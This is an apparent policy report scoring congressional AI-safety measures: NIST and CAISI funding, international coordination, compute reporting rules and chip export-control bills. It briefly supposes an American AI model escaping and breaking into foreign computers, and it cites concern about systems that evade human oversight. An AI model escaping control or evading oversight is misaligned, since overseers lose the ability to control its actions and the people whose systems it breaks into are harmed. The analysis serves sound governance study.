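Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions for 2026, which direct NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of its AI effort through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI $3 million without breaking the instructions. In April 2026 some House members urged the appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published,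 simply described the $10 million as allocated to CAISI.

These instructions are in an explanatory statement, not in the act. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the statement the same effect on how agencies divide the money as the usual report from House and Senate negotiators. Agencies nearly always follow such reports, though courts don't treat them as law. Public money for testing dangerous AI therefore scores 6, but only barely, because Congress could eliminate it next year.

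Congress provided NIST with $1.85 billion for 2026, but funding for its laboratories' own programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The scientists who might develop better tests for AI therefore had slightly less to share than the year before. The administration had asked for $831.9 million for NIST as a whole, a cut of about $628 million, according to NIST (2025). Congress instead raised NIST's main research account by $392 million. All of that increase went to earmarks, which fund projects that members of Congress pick for particular institutions. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists $405.3 million of earmarks in the account.

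### Two prices for the same centre

In June 2026 Obernolte backed two different budgets for CAISI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and to the private verifiers it licensed, and spend that income "without further appropriation". It would therefore not depend entirely on the yearly spending bills, but the section creating it would expire three years after enactment.

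Obernolte's separate bill on the centre, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The draft involves more money partly because it would have CAISI license and supervise the verifiers, which is expensive. Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously and put off any change to the funding. The committee's text also provides for a study that could recommend how much money the centre should get (House Science Committee, 2026). The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

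The discussion draft has a title on research, with sections on test facilities, public data, prize competitions called grand challenges, the National AI Research Resource and liquid cooling for computers. None of the headings mentions safety. The draft instead assigns safety research to CAISI, which would study the risks of advanced AI and support voluntary guidelines on *interpretability*, the ability to understand how a model reaches its outputs. The $100 million would have to cover this work, the supervision of verifiers and more than twenty other tasks.

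None of this money is available until Congress appropriates it. The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 science spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) found that the bill would cut funding for federal science agencies, though by less than the president wanted. The NSF's budget would fall to $7 billion, 20 per cent below 2026, according to the newsletter *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward with Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*. By November, after the fiscal year had begun, Congress had left the final decisions to the weeks between the election and the end of its term.

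### Federal money and company money

Bengio's ratio can't be calculated exactly, but a rough comparison suggests how far spending is from it. The federal spending for fiscal 2026 that can most clearly be called AI safety work is CAISI's $10 million. Suppose that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together make $700 billion a year in capital expenditures, or about $80 million an hour. At that rate, they would spend as much as CAISI's budget in seven and a half minutes, and as much as the whole $55 million for NIST's AI work in 41 minutes.

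The comparison is unfair in several ways. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, many of which serve existing customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so these four companies' totals include only part of what the leading developers use. Companies also pay for safety research themselves, which Bengio would have counted. The government figure omits NSF grants, military and Energy Department research, and anything classified.

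Correcting for all this would narrow the gap but not close it. Even if only 1 per cent of the $700 billion made AI more capable, and the government spent ten times the amount labelled as safety spending, the ratio would still be $7 billion to $100 million, or 70 to 1.

The absolute amount also matters because CAISI needs computers as well as staff. At $2 an hour each, $10 million would rent about 570 advanced chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. That is enough to test a model, which takes far less computing than training one, but not to support the kind of laboratory that Bengio described in December 2023.

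### Why this was the easiest proposal to support

Research grants don't require any company to delay a product or open its records, and universities in every state can apply for them. The roadmap called for researchers in all 50 states to be able to take part, which gives every senator a local reason to vote for the funding. Rounds argued that the spending would "pay dividends to the taxpayers" in the long term and compared it with China's, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). People who think the danger of rogue AI is nonsense can accept that argument as easily as people who fear extinction.

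That broad appeal also explains the main objection, that the professors had asked for safety research but Congress agreed to support research in general. Most of the roadmap's priorities would make AI more capable, more widely used or cheaper to run. Bengio wanted safety to catch up with capabilities, which a larger budget for both doesn't achieve.

Supporters of general funding can fairly reply that nobody knows which research will matter for safety, and that some of the most useful results may come from people who only wanted to understand how neural networks work. Academics with their own computers can also check companies' claims about their models. A strict rule about what counts as safety would exclude some of this work and encourage other applicants to label their work as safety research.

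This is a good argument against defining safety research too narrowly, but Congress could still reserve a share of the money for it and let expert reviewers decide what qualifies. Ten per cent of the senators' $32 billion would have been $3.2 billion a year, or 320 times the most that CAISI has received. The roadmap reserved nothing for safety, so safety researchers would have had to compete for the money with everyone else working on AI.

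## International coordination on AI safety

Bengio, Russell and Marcus all told senators that AI needed international rules as well as American ones, but they wanted different international bodies. Congress has mostly preferred to cooperate with allies. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to form a coalition of friendly governments. A bill seeking a worldwide agreement to ban superintelligence has been introduced but has gone no further, and Bengio's proposal for shared laboratories still scores 0.

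### Four kinds of coordination

"International coordination" can mean at least four arrangements, which ask very different things of a government.

| Arrangement | What governments agree to do | Who has to join | Existing or past example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technical standards | Test AI in the same way, and enforce the standards at home | Any group of countries | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
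| Joint research body | Pay for research together and share the results | Any group that can afford it | CERN |
| Treaty with inspection | Accept limits and let outsiders check | Every country able to break the limits | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Alliance against rivals | Share technology with members and keep it from others | Allies only | The Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc |

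A treaty to prevent dangerous AI would have to include China, while an American-led alliance would exist largely to keep China behind in AI. Countries could cooperate on standards and research under either arrangement.

People often blur different kinds of proposals for international coordination on AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told a Senate forum that some proposals aim to build political consensus, some to coordinate policy and some to write standards. She grouped "a CERN for AI" with a body like the IAEA, although CERN does physics research and the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. A senator who praises a CERN for AI could therefore mean a laboratory or a regulator.

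### What the three professors wanted

In July 2023 Russell wrote that an international coordinating body "seems essential", but that its supporters disagreed about whether to model it on the IAEA, ICAO or the International Maritime Organization. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, whereas the aviation and shipping bodies mainly write rules for their member governments to enforce, so Russell left open whether the new body could inspect anything. He was more definite about research, suggesting a separate organisation that could fund and coordinate safety work without a central laboratory. He repeated both proposals that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023).

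Russell wanted governments to work out the details before a summit that British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was planning. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI at that summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They asked Bengio to lead a scientific report on AI safety but didn't create a coordinating body.

Marcus asked for "a global AI agency to coordinate international policy" in his written answers of June 2023. He had already proposed one in *The Economist* with Anka Reuel, an AI researcher. His main argument to the Senate, according to the official record (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), was that companies would not want to train 190 versions of an expensive model, one for each country. This overstates the problem, because a company can usually adapt one trained model to local rules for a small fraction of the original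 cost. Repeating the safety tests in every country would still be expensive, and shared standards would let every country accept the same test.

Senator Durbin asked how an international body could get the authority to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus answered that this was "probably over my pay grade". His proposal is closest to shared standards, since he offered no way to make an unwilling country obey.

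Altman then told the senators that he supported the idea, and cited the IAEA as a precedent. Marcus later wrote that Altman had told him of his support before the hearing began, and that he had urged Altman to tell the Senate.

Bengio made the most extensive proposal, a treaty with a UN agency that would standardise who may use powerful AI systems, what safety limits apply and how countries defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks. National regulators would enforce minimum standards, and trade barriers would pressure countries that ignored them. In his December statement, he suggested that governments might exclude countries from the AI supply chain if they refused to sign the treaty.

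Bengio wanted the joint research laboratories to be in liberal democracies, which officials in Beijing might reasonably see as an alliance against them. A country can join such an alliance and still sign treaties with its rival, as the United States did when it led NATO and signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Still, the laboratories would make it harder to persuade Beijing to agree to an AI treaty, and Congress would be harder to persuade to fund them if the United States had signed one with China.

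### What Congress can do about foreign policy

The president negotiates treaties with other countries, but the Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The House has no vote on a treaty, though both chambers must pass any law needed to carry it out. Presidents often make *executive agreements* instead, which don't need the Senate's consent. These are much faster to make, but a later president can usually drop them just as fast.

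Congress can also fund or refuse to fund American membership in an international body. It can order an agency to seek an agreement, but presidents of both parties have treated such orders as advice. The Supreme Court wrote in 1936 that Congress has no power to intrude on negotiations with other countries.

Finally, either chamber can pass a resolution stating its opinion. Such resolutions have no legal force, but they can matter if they show how senators would vote on a treaty. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which did this, but never sent it to the Senate. An AI treaty that restricted American companies but not Chinese ones would probably not be ratified either.

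### From keeping AI away from rivals to seeking a ban

In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the 2023 licensing framework's section on national security and international competition calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models, hardware and other technology from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights. It does not propose a treaty, an international agency or joint research. Three professors and Altman had asked Blumenthal and Hawley for international cooperation, but the senators included only measures that exclude rivals. Chip export controls have since become the most developed part of that approach.

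The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, one of the two bills to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, was more supportive of international cooperation. It would have directed the Commerce and State departments and the White House science office to form a coalition with like-minded governments, mainly to promote innovation and common technical standards. It also supported research projects with partner countries, through grants rather than a shared institution. The Commerce Committee approved the bill, so a coalition of allies scores 4. The coalition would have been narrower than Marcus's agency, which he said had to involve the whole world.

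The Biden administration went ahead without the bill. In November 2024 it formed a network with AI safety institutes and similar offices from nine other governments to compare testing methods. China was not a member.

The Sanders-Casar bill goes furthest towards a worldwide agreement. According to the sponsors' summary of 3 September 2026, it would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Roll Call reported that the new AI department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. This scores 3, the highest for anything resembling Bengio's treaty.

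Even if the bill became law, the president would decide whether to negotiate and what to offer. A president who opposed the ban could hold one fruitless meeting and claim to have pursued an agreement. The clause on export controls also fits awkwardly with the rest of the bill, because the United States would be asking China to sign an agreement while denying it technology. Negotiators might offer to relax the controls in return for a signature, but many of the controls' supporters would strongly oppose that trade.

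### The White House rejects global rules but talks to China

The International AI Safety Report began as a scientific report at Bletchley Park. Bengio chaired the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. In February 2026 *TIME* reported that the United States had withheld its support. The report summarises research and doesn't recommend policies, so supporting it would have committed the administration to very little. An administration that withheld even this support was unlikely to accept a treaty with inspectors.

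At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected international efforts to regulate AI and said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Amodei and Altman were about to go to the UN to ask for oversight themselves.

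The administration coordinates with other countries on AI when it favors the outcome. For example, the G20 principles against new AI regulators are a shared international position, and Forkast reports that China endorsed them along with all the other members.

Trump's objection to global control did not rule out a deal between two countries. After he met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

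Voice of America reported a more specific claim from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that the two leaders had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had publicly agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, because armies use software to help make thousands of decisions a day. Without a written text, outsiders can't tell what counts as taking part in a decision, or whether a general who approves a list of targets in ten seconds has done so.

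The incident channel may be the more useful result. It resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which made it easier to explain an accident before the other side reacted, though it didn't limit either side's weapons. If an American model escaped and broke into Chinese computers, officials in Beijing might assume it was a deliberate attack without the channel. The channel needed no vote in Congress, so it doesn't change any of the scores.

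### Who should act first

Many opponents of strict American rules say that the rules would fail unless China adopted them too. Senator Lindsey Graham raised this with Altman in May 2023, saying that Congress would never get AI right without "the China part of it", according to Hendrix's transcript. Altman replied that some set of controls had to have global effect, though this need not involve a world organisation.

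The argument contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first, that American rules can't reduce the risk from Chinese models, is true. The second, that American rules would make the world as a whole no safer or even less safe, depends on how much rivals would gain from an American slowdown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI disaster over some period is 10 per cent, with seven points coming from American models and three from everyone else's. An American law that halves the American share lowers the total to 6.5 per cent. If rivals then race ahead and their share grows to five points, the total is 8.5 per cent, still below the original 10. The law increases the total risk only if it adds more than 3.5 points to the risk from abroad. Someone who thinks that Chinese developers are much more careless than American ones, or that a Chinese lead would itself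 be a disaster, may well believe that the law would add that much.

Supporters of domestic rules reply that a country needs them before it can make a credible agreement, because a government that doesn't know which companies are training large models can't promise to limit them. Russell made a similar point, writing that the United States would struggle to take part in global coordination if several agencies and committees shared responsibility for AI. Altman also told the Senate that the United States should lead and "do things first".

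The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and one of Russell's examples of successful agreement, supports this reply. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing these chemicals in 1978, nine years before governments signed the treaty. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as Bengio would do with AI. But AI is a harder case, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals and no army thought it would lose a war without them.

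Sanders prefers a nuclear comparison, and told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to sit down with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a treaty. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5. But it is a poor precedent for pausing first, because the United States had begun placing new missiles of this kind in Europe in 1983 and gave them up only when the Soviet Union gave up its own. The Sanders-Casar bill would stop advanced American AI development at once and seek agreements afterwards, so China would get the pause without offering anything for it.

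A law could avoid this by specifying the American limits in advance and bringing them into force only when China accepted equivalent ones. Negotiators could then make a definite offer. But China could delay the American rules indefinitely by refusing to sign, and a domestic accident would be just as likely in the meantime.

### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

Both sides of this dispute usually want an agreement that can be verified. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Roll Call that the United States urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Alliance for Secure AI also wants a verifiable agreement with China.

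The IAEA is a less encouraging model than it sounds, because an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, which are exempt from full IAEA inspections. Those inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including these two, choose which of their civilian sites to open. If inspectors find that a country has cheated, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

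Inspectors would also have less to look at than under the 1987 treaty, which let them count missiles and watch crews destroy them. They can't count copies of a model, but training a large one takes a lot of equipment. If an advanced chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations keeps about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. Including cooling, these might draw 45 megawatts, as much as over 35,000 American homes. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A stricter limit would be harder to verify. At the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a developer would need only about 3,200 chips for the same 90 days, and these would fit in an ordinary data centre.

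Inspectors who found a data center would still not know what its chips were being used for, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. To find out which, they would need to see the software or the records of what the chips had done, and both governments would worry that this access could be used for spying.

Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating if it has enough time. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret programme. They would have an 83 per cent chance of discovering a nuclear weapons programme that takes five years, but only about a 9 per cent chance of discovering a training run that takes three months. Once the run is over, the developer can copy the result onto a few disks. Inspectors would do better to watch for the construction of unusually large data centres, which takes much longer than a training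 run, but this doesn't help with data centres that already exist.

To ban superintelligence, governments, including China's, would first have to agree on what it is, a problem that a limit on computing doesn't have. The American sponsors have used more than one definition. Their summary of 3 September described a ban on systems that merely match human performance, but the bill they introduced three weeks later covers only systems that exceed it in most domains or tasks, according to Stan.

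## Oversight of computing power and the move to export controls

Many plans for controlling AI begin with computing power because officials can count chips much more easily than they can define superintelligence. In 2023 Russell and Bengio wanted the government to track the computing power behind the largest AI systems, including those built in the United States. Congress has instead focused mostly on keeping American chips out of China. By 5 December 2026 the House had passed one bill for this purpose, and leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three others into the annual defense bill, but none of the four would give the government information about AI training runs in the United States.

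### Why regulators watch chips

Russell's written statement contains the basic argument for overseeing computing power. He thought that policing the spread of software was practically impossible, but a factory for high-end chips costs tens of billions of dollars, so very few companies own one. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An official could therefore learn a lot about where the chips go by asking these three companies.

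Computing power is also a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei*, Amodei (2023) told the senators that the power of an AI system depends on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of its algorithms. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but may have no way to see a better algorithm, which can be a page of code kept inside the company.

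Governments can use computing power to oversee AI in at least five ways, which differ a great deal in what they achieve.

| Rule | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs | Developers tell the government when they train a model above some size | It doesn't stop a dangerous run |
| Registration of data centres | Owners report where large groups of chips are | What the chips are doing |
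| Limits on training | The law forbids runs above some size | Smaller models trained with better methods |
| Checks built into chips | A chip refuses unapproved software, or proves where it is | Chips made before the rule |
| Export controls | Sellers need a licence to send chips to certain countries | Everything that happens at home |

People in the field call all five "compute governance", which hides a disagreement, because senators who want to inspect every large American data centre and those who only want to hold China back can both claim to support it.

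### Who asked for what in 2023

Russell wanted hardware, and perhaps large training runs, to be registered. He also wanted computers that would refuse to run unsafe software, as a defence against people who ignore the law. He suggested that software companies could speed up the change by releasing new versions that ran only on such computers.

Russell preferred proofs of safety to producers' signatures, partly because proofs would remove the need for "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". He had asked for licences himself, but he hoped that hardware would eventually replace some of them. In December 2023 he mentioned the plan to the Senate again, as a way to prevent accidental and deliberate use of unsafe systems.

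Bengio treated computing power, algorithms and data as the sources of an AI system's "raw intellectual power", and suggested that governments monitor all three and possibly restrict them. To support his proposed registration rule for large models, he linked to a paper by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, on how governments could verify compliance with rules about large training runs. In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors could later check whether the copies matched the owner's account of the run.

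The Future of Life Institute also wanted registration, but its request went further. Aguirre wanted the government to have the legal and technical means to impose an immediate pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4. Neither professor asked for that pause in their written statement.

Amodei instead made securing the AI supply chain the first of his three recommendations, to keep the American lead and to keep the technology from "bad actors". He listed chipmaking machines, chips, and trained models, which thieves might steal from a company's servers. He argued that securing these would give the United States "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. He accepted that those standards might slow AI development substantially.

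According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here*, Amodei's testimony prompted lawmakers to stress the importance of secure supply chains. The Commerce Department had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, nine months before he spoke, so he can't have given Washington the idea of chip controls.

The trade barriers Bengio proposed are a little like export controls, but a country could end them by adopting the common safety standards, an option the chip bills in Congress don't give China.

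### The 2023 reporting rule

Three months after the hearing, President Biden ordered something close to what Bengio wanted. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

- **Training runs.** Companies developing a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.
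- **Computing clusters.** Anyone who owned or acquired a very large cluster had to report its location and total power. The order covered clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

The second threshold was high. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second has a theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to qualify. A data centre with a third as many could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days without appearing on the list. The developer would still have had to report the run, so the two duties together covered more than either alone.

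The order didn't let officials stop a training run. Critics also thought it strained the Defense Production Act, which they said Congress had written for steel and ammunition, not for reports about software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that would require quarterly reports, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had not voted on the reporting rule, so it couldn't score anything on the scale, and the president could end it without Congress's permission.

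Romney's group had tried to put some of this into law. Its April 2024 framework would have made companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power report big purchases and vet their customers. The bill that followed in December kept registration for very large data centres but would have required identity checks only on foreign customers. Data centre registration therefore scores 3, and it has not advanced since the bill expired.

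Later bills on AI safety use computing power mostly to decide which developers they cover. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both apply above 10²⁶ operations, and both rely on developers to count their own operations. Neither requires chip sellers or cloud companies to report who is running very large jobs, so a company that didn't disclose that it was covered might go unnoticed. S. 2938 does ask the Energy Department to study ways of monitoring hardware. The Sanders-Casar bill, which scores 3, would limit training itself by pausing models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Russell's proposal for chips that refuse to run unsafe software still scores 0.

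### The export bills

Export controls on chips are mostly regulations that the Commerce Department can change without a vote in Congress. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need an export licence and which countries can receive them. Many members of Congress no longer trust it with those decisions. In the House debate on the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained that Trump had repealed Biden's last rule on AI chips and put nothing in its place. The administration also lets Nvidia apply to sell China its H200 chip, one generation behind its leading Blackwell line. The bills would write tighter controls into law.

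| Bill | Leading sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (Republican) | Let BIS control the renting of chips over the internet | Passed the House in January 2026 | 5 |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (Republican), Warren (Democrat) | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones | Passed the Senate inside the 2025 defense bill, then removed | 5 |
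| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (Republican), Foster (Democrat) | Require checks on where exported chips are | House committee approval in March 2026 | 4 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast and Banks (Republicans) | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | House committee approval in January 2026 | 4 |

Two export control bills have won votes that no AI safety bill has matched. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, and all 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51 to 0. The same committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release by its sponsor, Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that this vote came a week after prosecutors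 charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server company, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

A Chinese company that can't buy a controlled chip can often rent one in someone else's data centre. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't consider cloud computing an export, so its rules don't apply. The Act would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled chip remotely and the Commerce Secretary decides that this could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Representative Huizenga told the House that if "you can't buy it", you shouldn't be able to rent it either.

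The bill gives BIS a power but doesn't require the agency to use it. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed its Senate companion, S. 3519, but the Senate has not passed it.

The Chip Security Act has changed considerably since May 2025. A text from that August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required chips to be fitted with a mechanism for verifying their location before export. The version that the committee approved is looser, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply. An attestation is a signed promise that the chips are still where they should be, so a company could comply without changing its chips. The office expected BIS to need only ten more employees to run the scheme, at a total cost of $12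 million up to 2031.

The tracker limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the message, and the chip replies using a secret key that no other chip has. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It therefore can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the key and having another computer in Singapore answer.

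The chip industry opposes the requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, the physicist who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November the company announced that many of its foreign cloud customers would have to use software that can track processors for government audits, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

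*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as the centrepiece of the package for the defense bill. Besides imposing the 18-month ban, the act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it would cover Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in overseas data centres. Taking part of the decision away from the president would be a significant change, because Congress has usually left individual export licences to the executive.

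### The defense bill

The Senate approved the GAIN AI Act, a popular measure, as part of its must-pass defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against the act with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final text that December. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana later accused the company of spending $5 million on the campaign.

In July 2026 senators tried again with three measures: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking machines. Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' defense bills in October. By then the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's. The House version lacked the chip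 controls, so negotiators would decide whether they survived.

Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the controls (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would not be at the negotiating table when he met Xi in September. Senate Democrats also held a news conference during the visit to press Trump on chips (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). They had some reason to worry, because a president who wants a deal with China can offer to relax controls much more easily if they exist only as regulations than if they are law.

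The last obstacle in Congress was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report of 3 December that Scott had signalled his support for the measures for the first time. Shortly afterwards, senators questioned Huang at a hearing, where he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. After the hearing, Banks gave PBS News his view of that testimony in *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

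House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures, and Bloomberg expected the final text within days. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it. If that happens, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act will go directly from 4 to 6 without a separate vote on either bill in either chamber.

### Whether this is the professors' proposal in a new form

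The export bills share some technology with the professors' proposals but have little else in common with them. Russell proposed a chip that would check what it was running, whereas a chip under the Chip Security Act would at most report its location. Bengio wanted the government to know about the largest models, and a location check would not provide that information.

The sponsors' reasons are different too. The chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said the Chip Security Act would protect "American jobs and industry" and deny computing power to adversaries (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). David Feith, a former security official, argued before the Senate Banking Committee in June for export controls to preserve American technological, economic and military advantages (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate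 Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). These are good reasons to restrict exports, but they would apply equally if AI were completely safe.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, was an exception in the House debate. He said that the Remote Access Security Act would help stop foreign rivals from training AI for weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or "systems that evade human oversight", the last of which is a concern Bengio shares. But the text the House passed does not list these uses, and it applies only to foreign users. It would not restrict an American company that rented the same chips to train a system that evaded human oversight.

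The bills are much closer to Amodei's testimony. He asked for controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and the defense package covers both. Anthropic repeated the request in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the controls. Amodei denied that he was trying to manipulate the chip market and said that Anthropic had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). The resemblance between his testimony and the bills doesn't prove that he influenced them, since many security officials wanted the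 same controls before he did.

He argued for export controls as a way to gain time for strict domestic rules, but Congress is close to enacting the controls without the rules. If it stops there, American developers will have a longer lead and no new duty to use it carefully.

Location checks could still become useful for safety. A government that wants to verify a limit on training has to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. A reliable tracker would show where the chips are and help count them. Records like those in Shavit's scheme could show how they are used. Other functions should be easier to add once every new chip has a secret key and a way to answer official messages.

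Verification faces two obstacles. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, while many of the largest training runs take place in the United States. Denying chips to China also makes verification harder. If American companies stop selling to China, Chinese developers will train on Chinese chips, which American inspectors will be unable to check. Compliance with a treaty would be easier to verify if both countries used chips with the same built-in records, but China might refuse such chips anyway. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip designed for the Chinese market contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

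### Efficiency, foreign chips and lost sales

Better algorithms weaken any rule based on counting operations. Amodei estimated in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, an eighth as many. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would then no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous. Congress would have to halve the threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability, and within a few years the law would apply to university laboratories.

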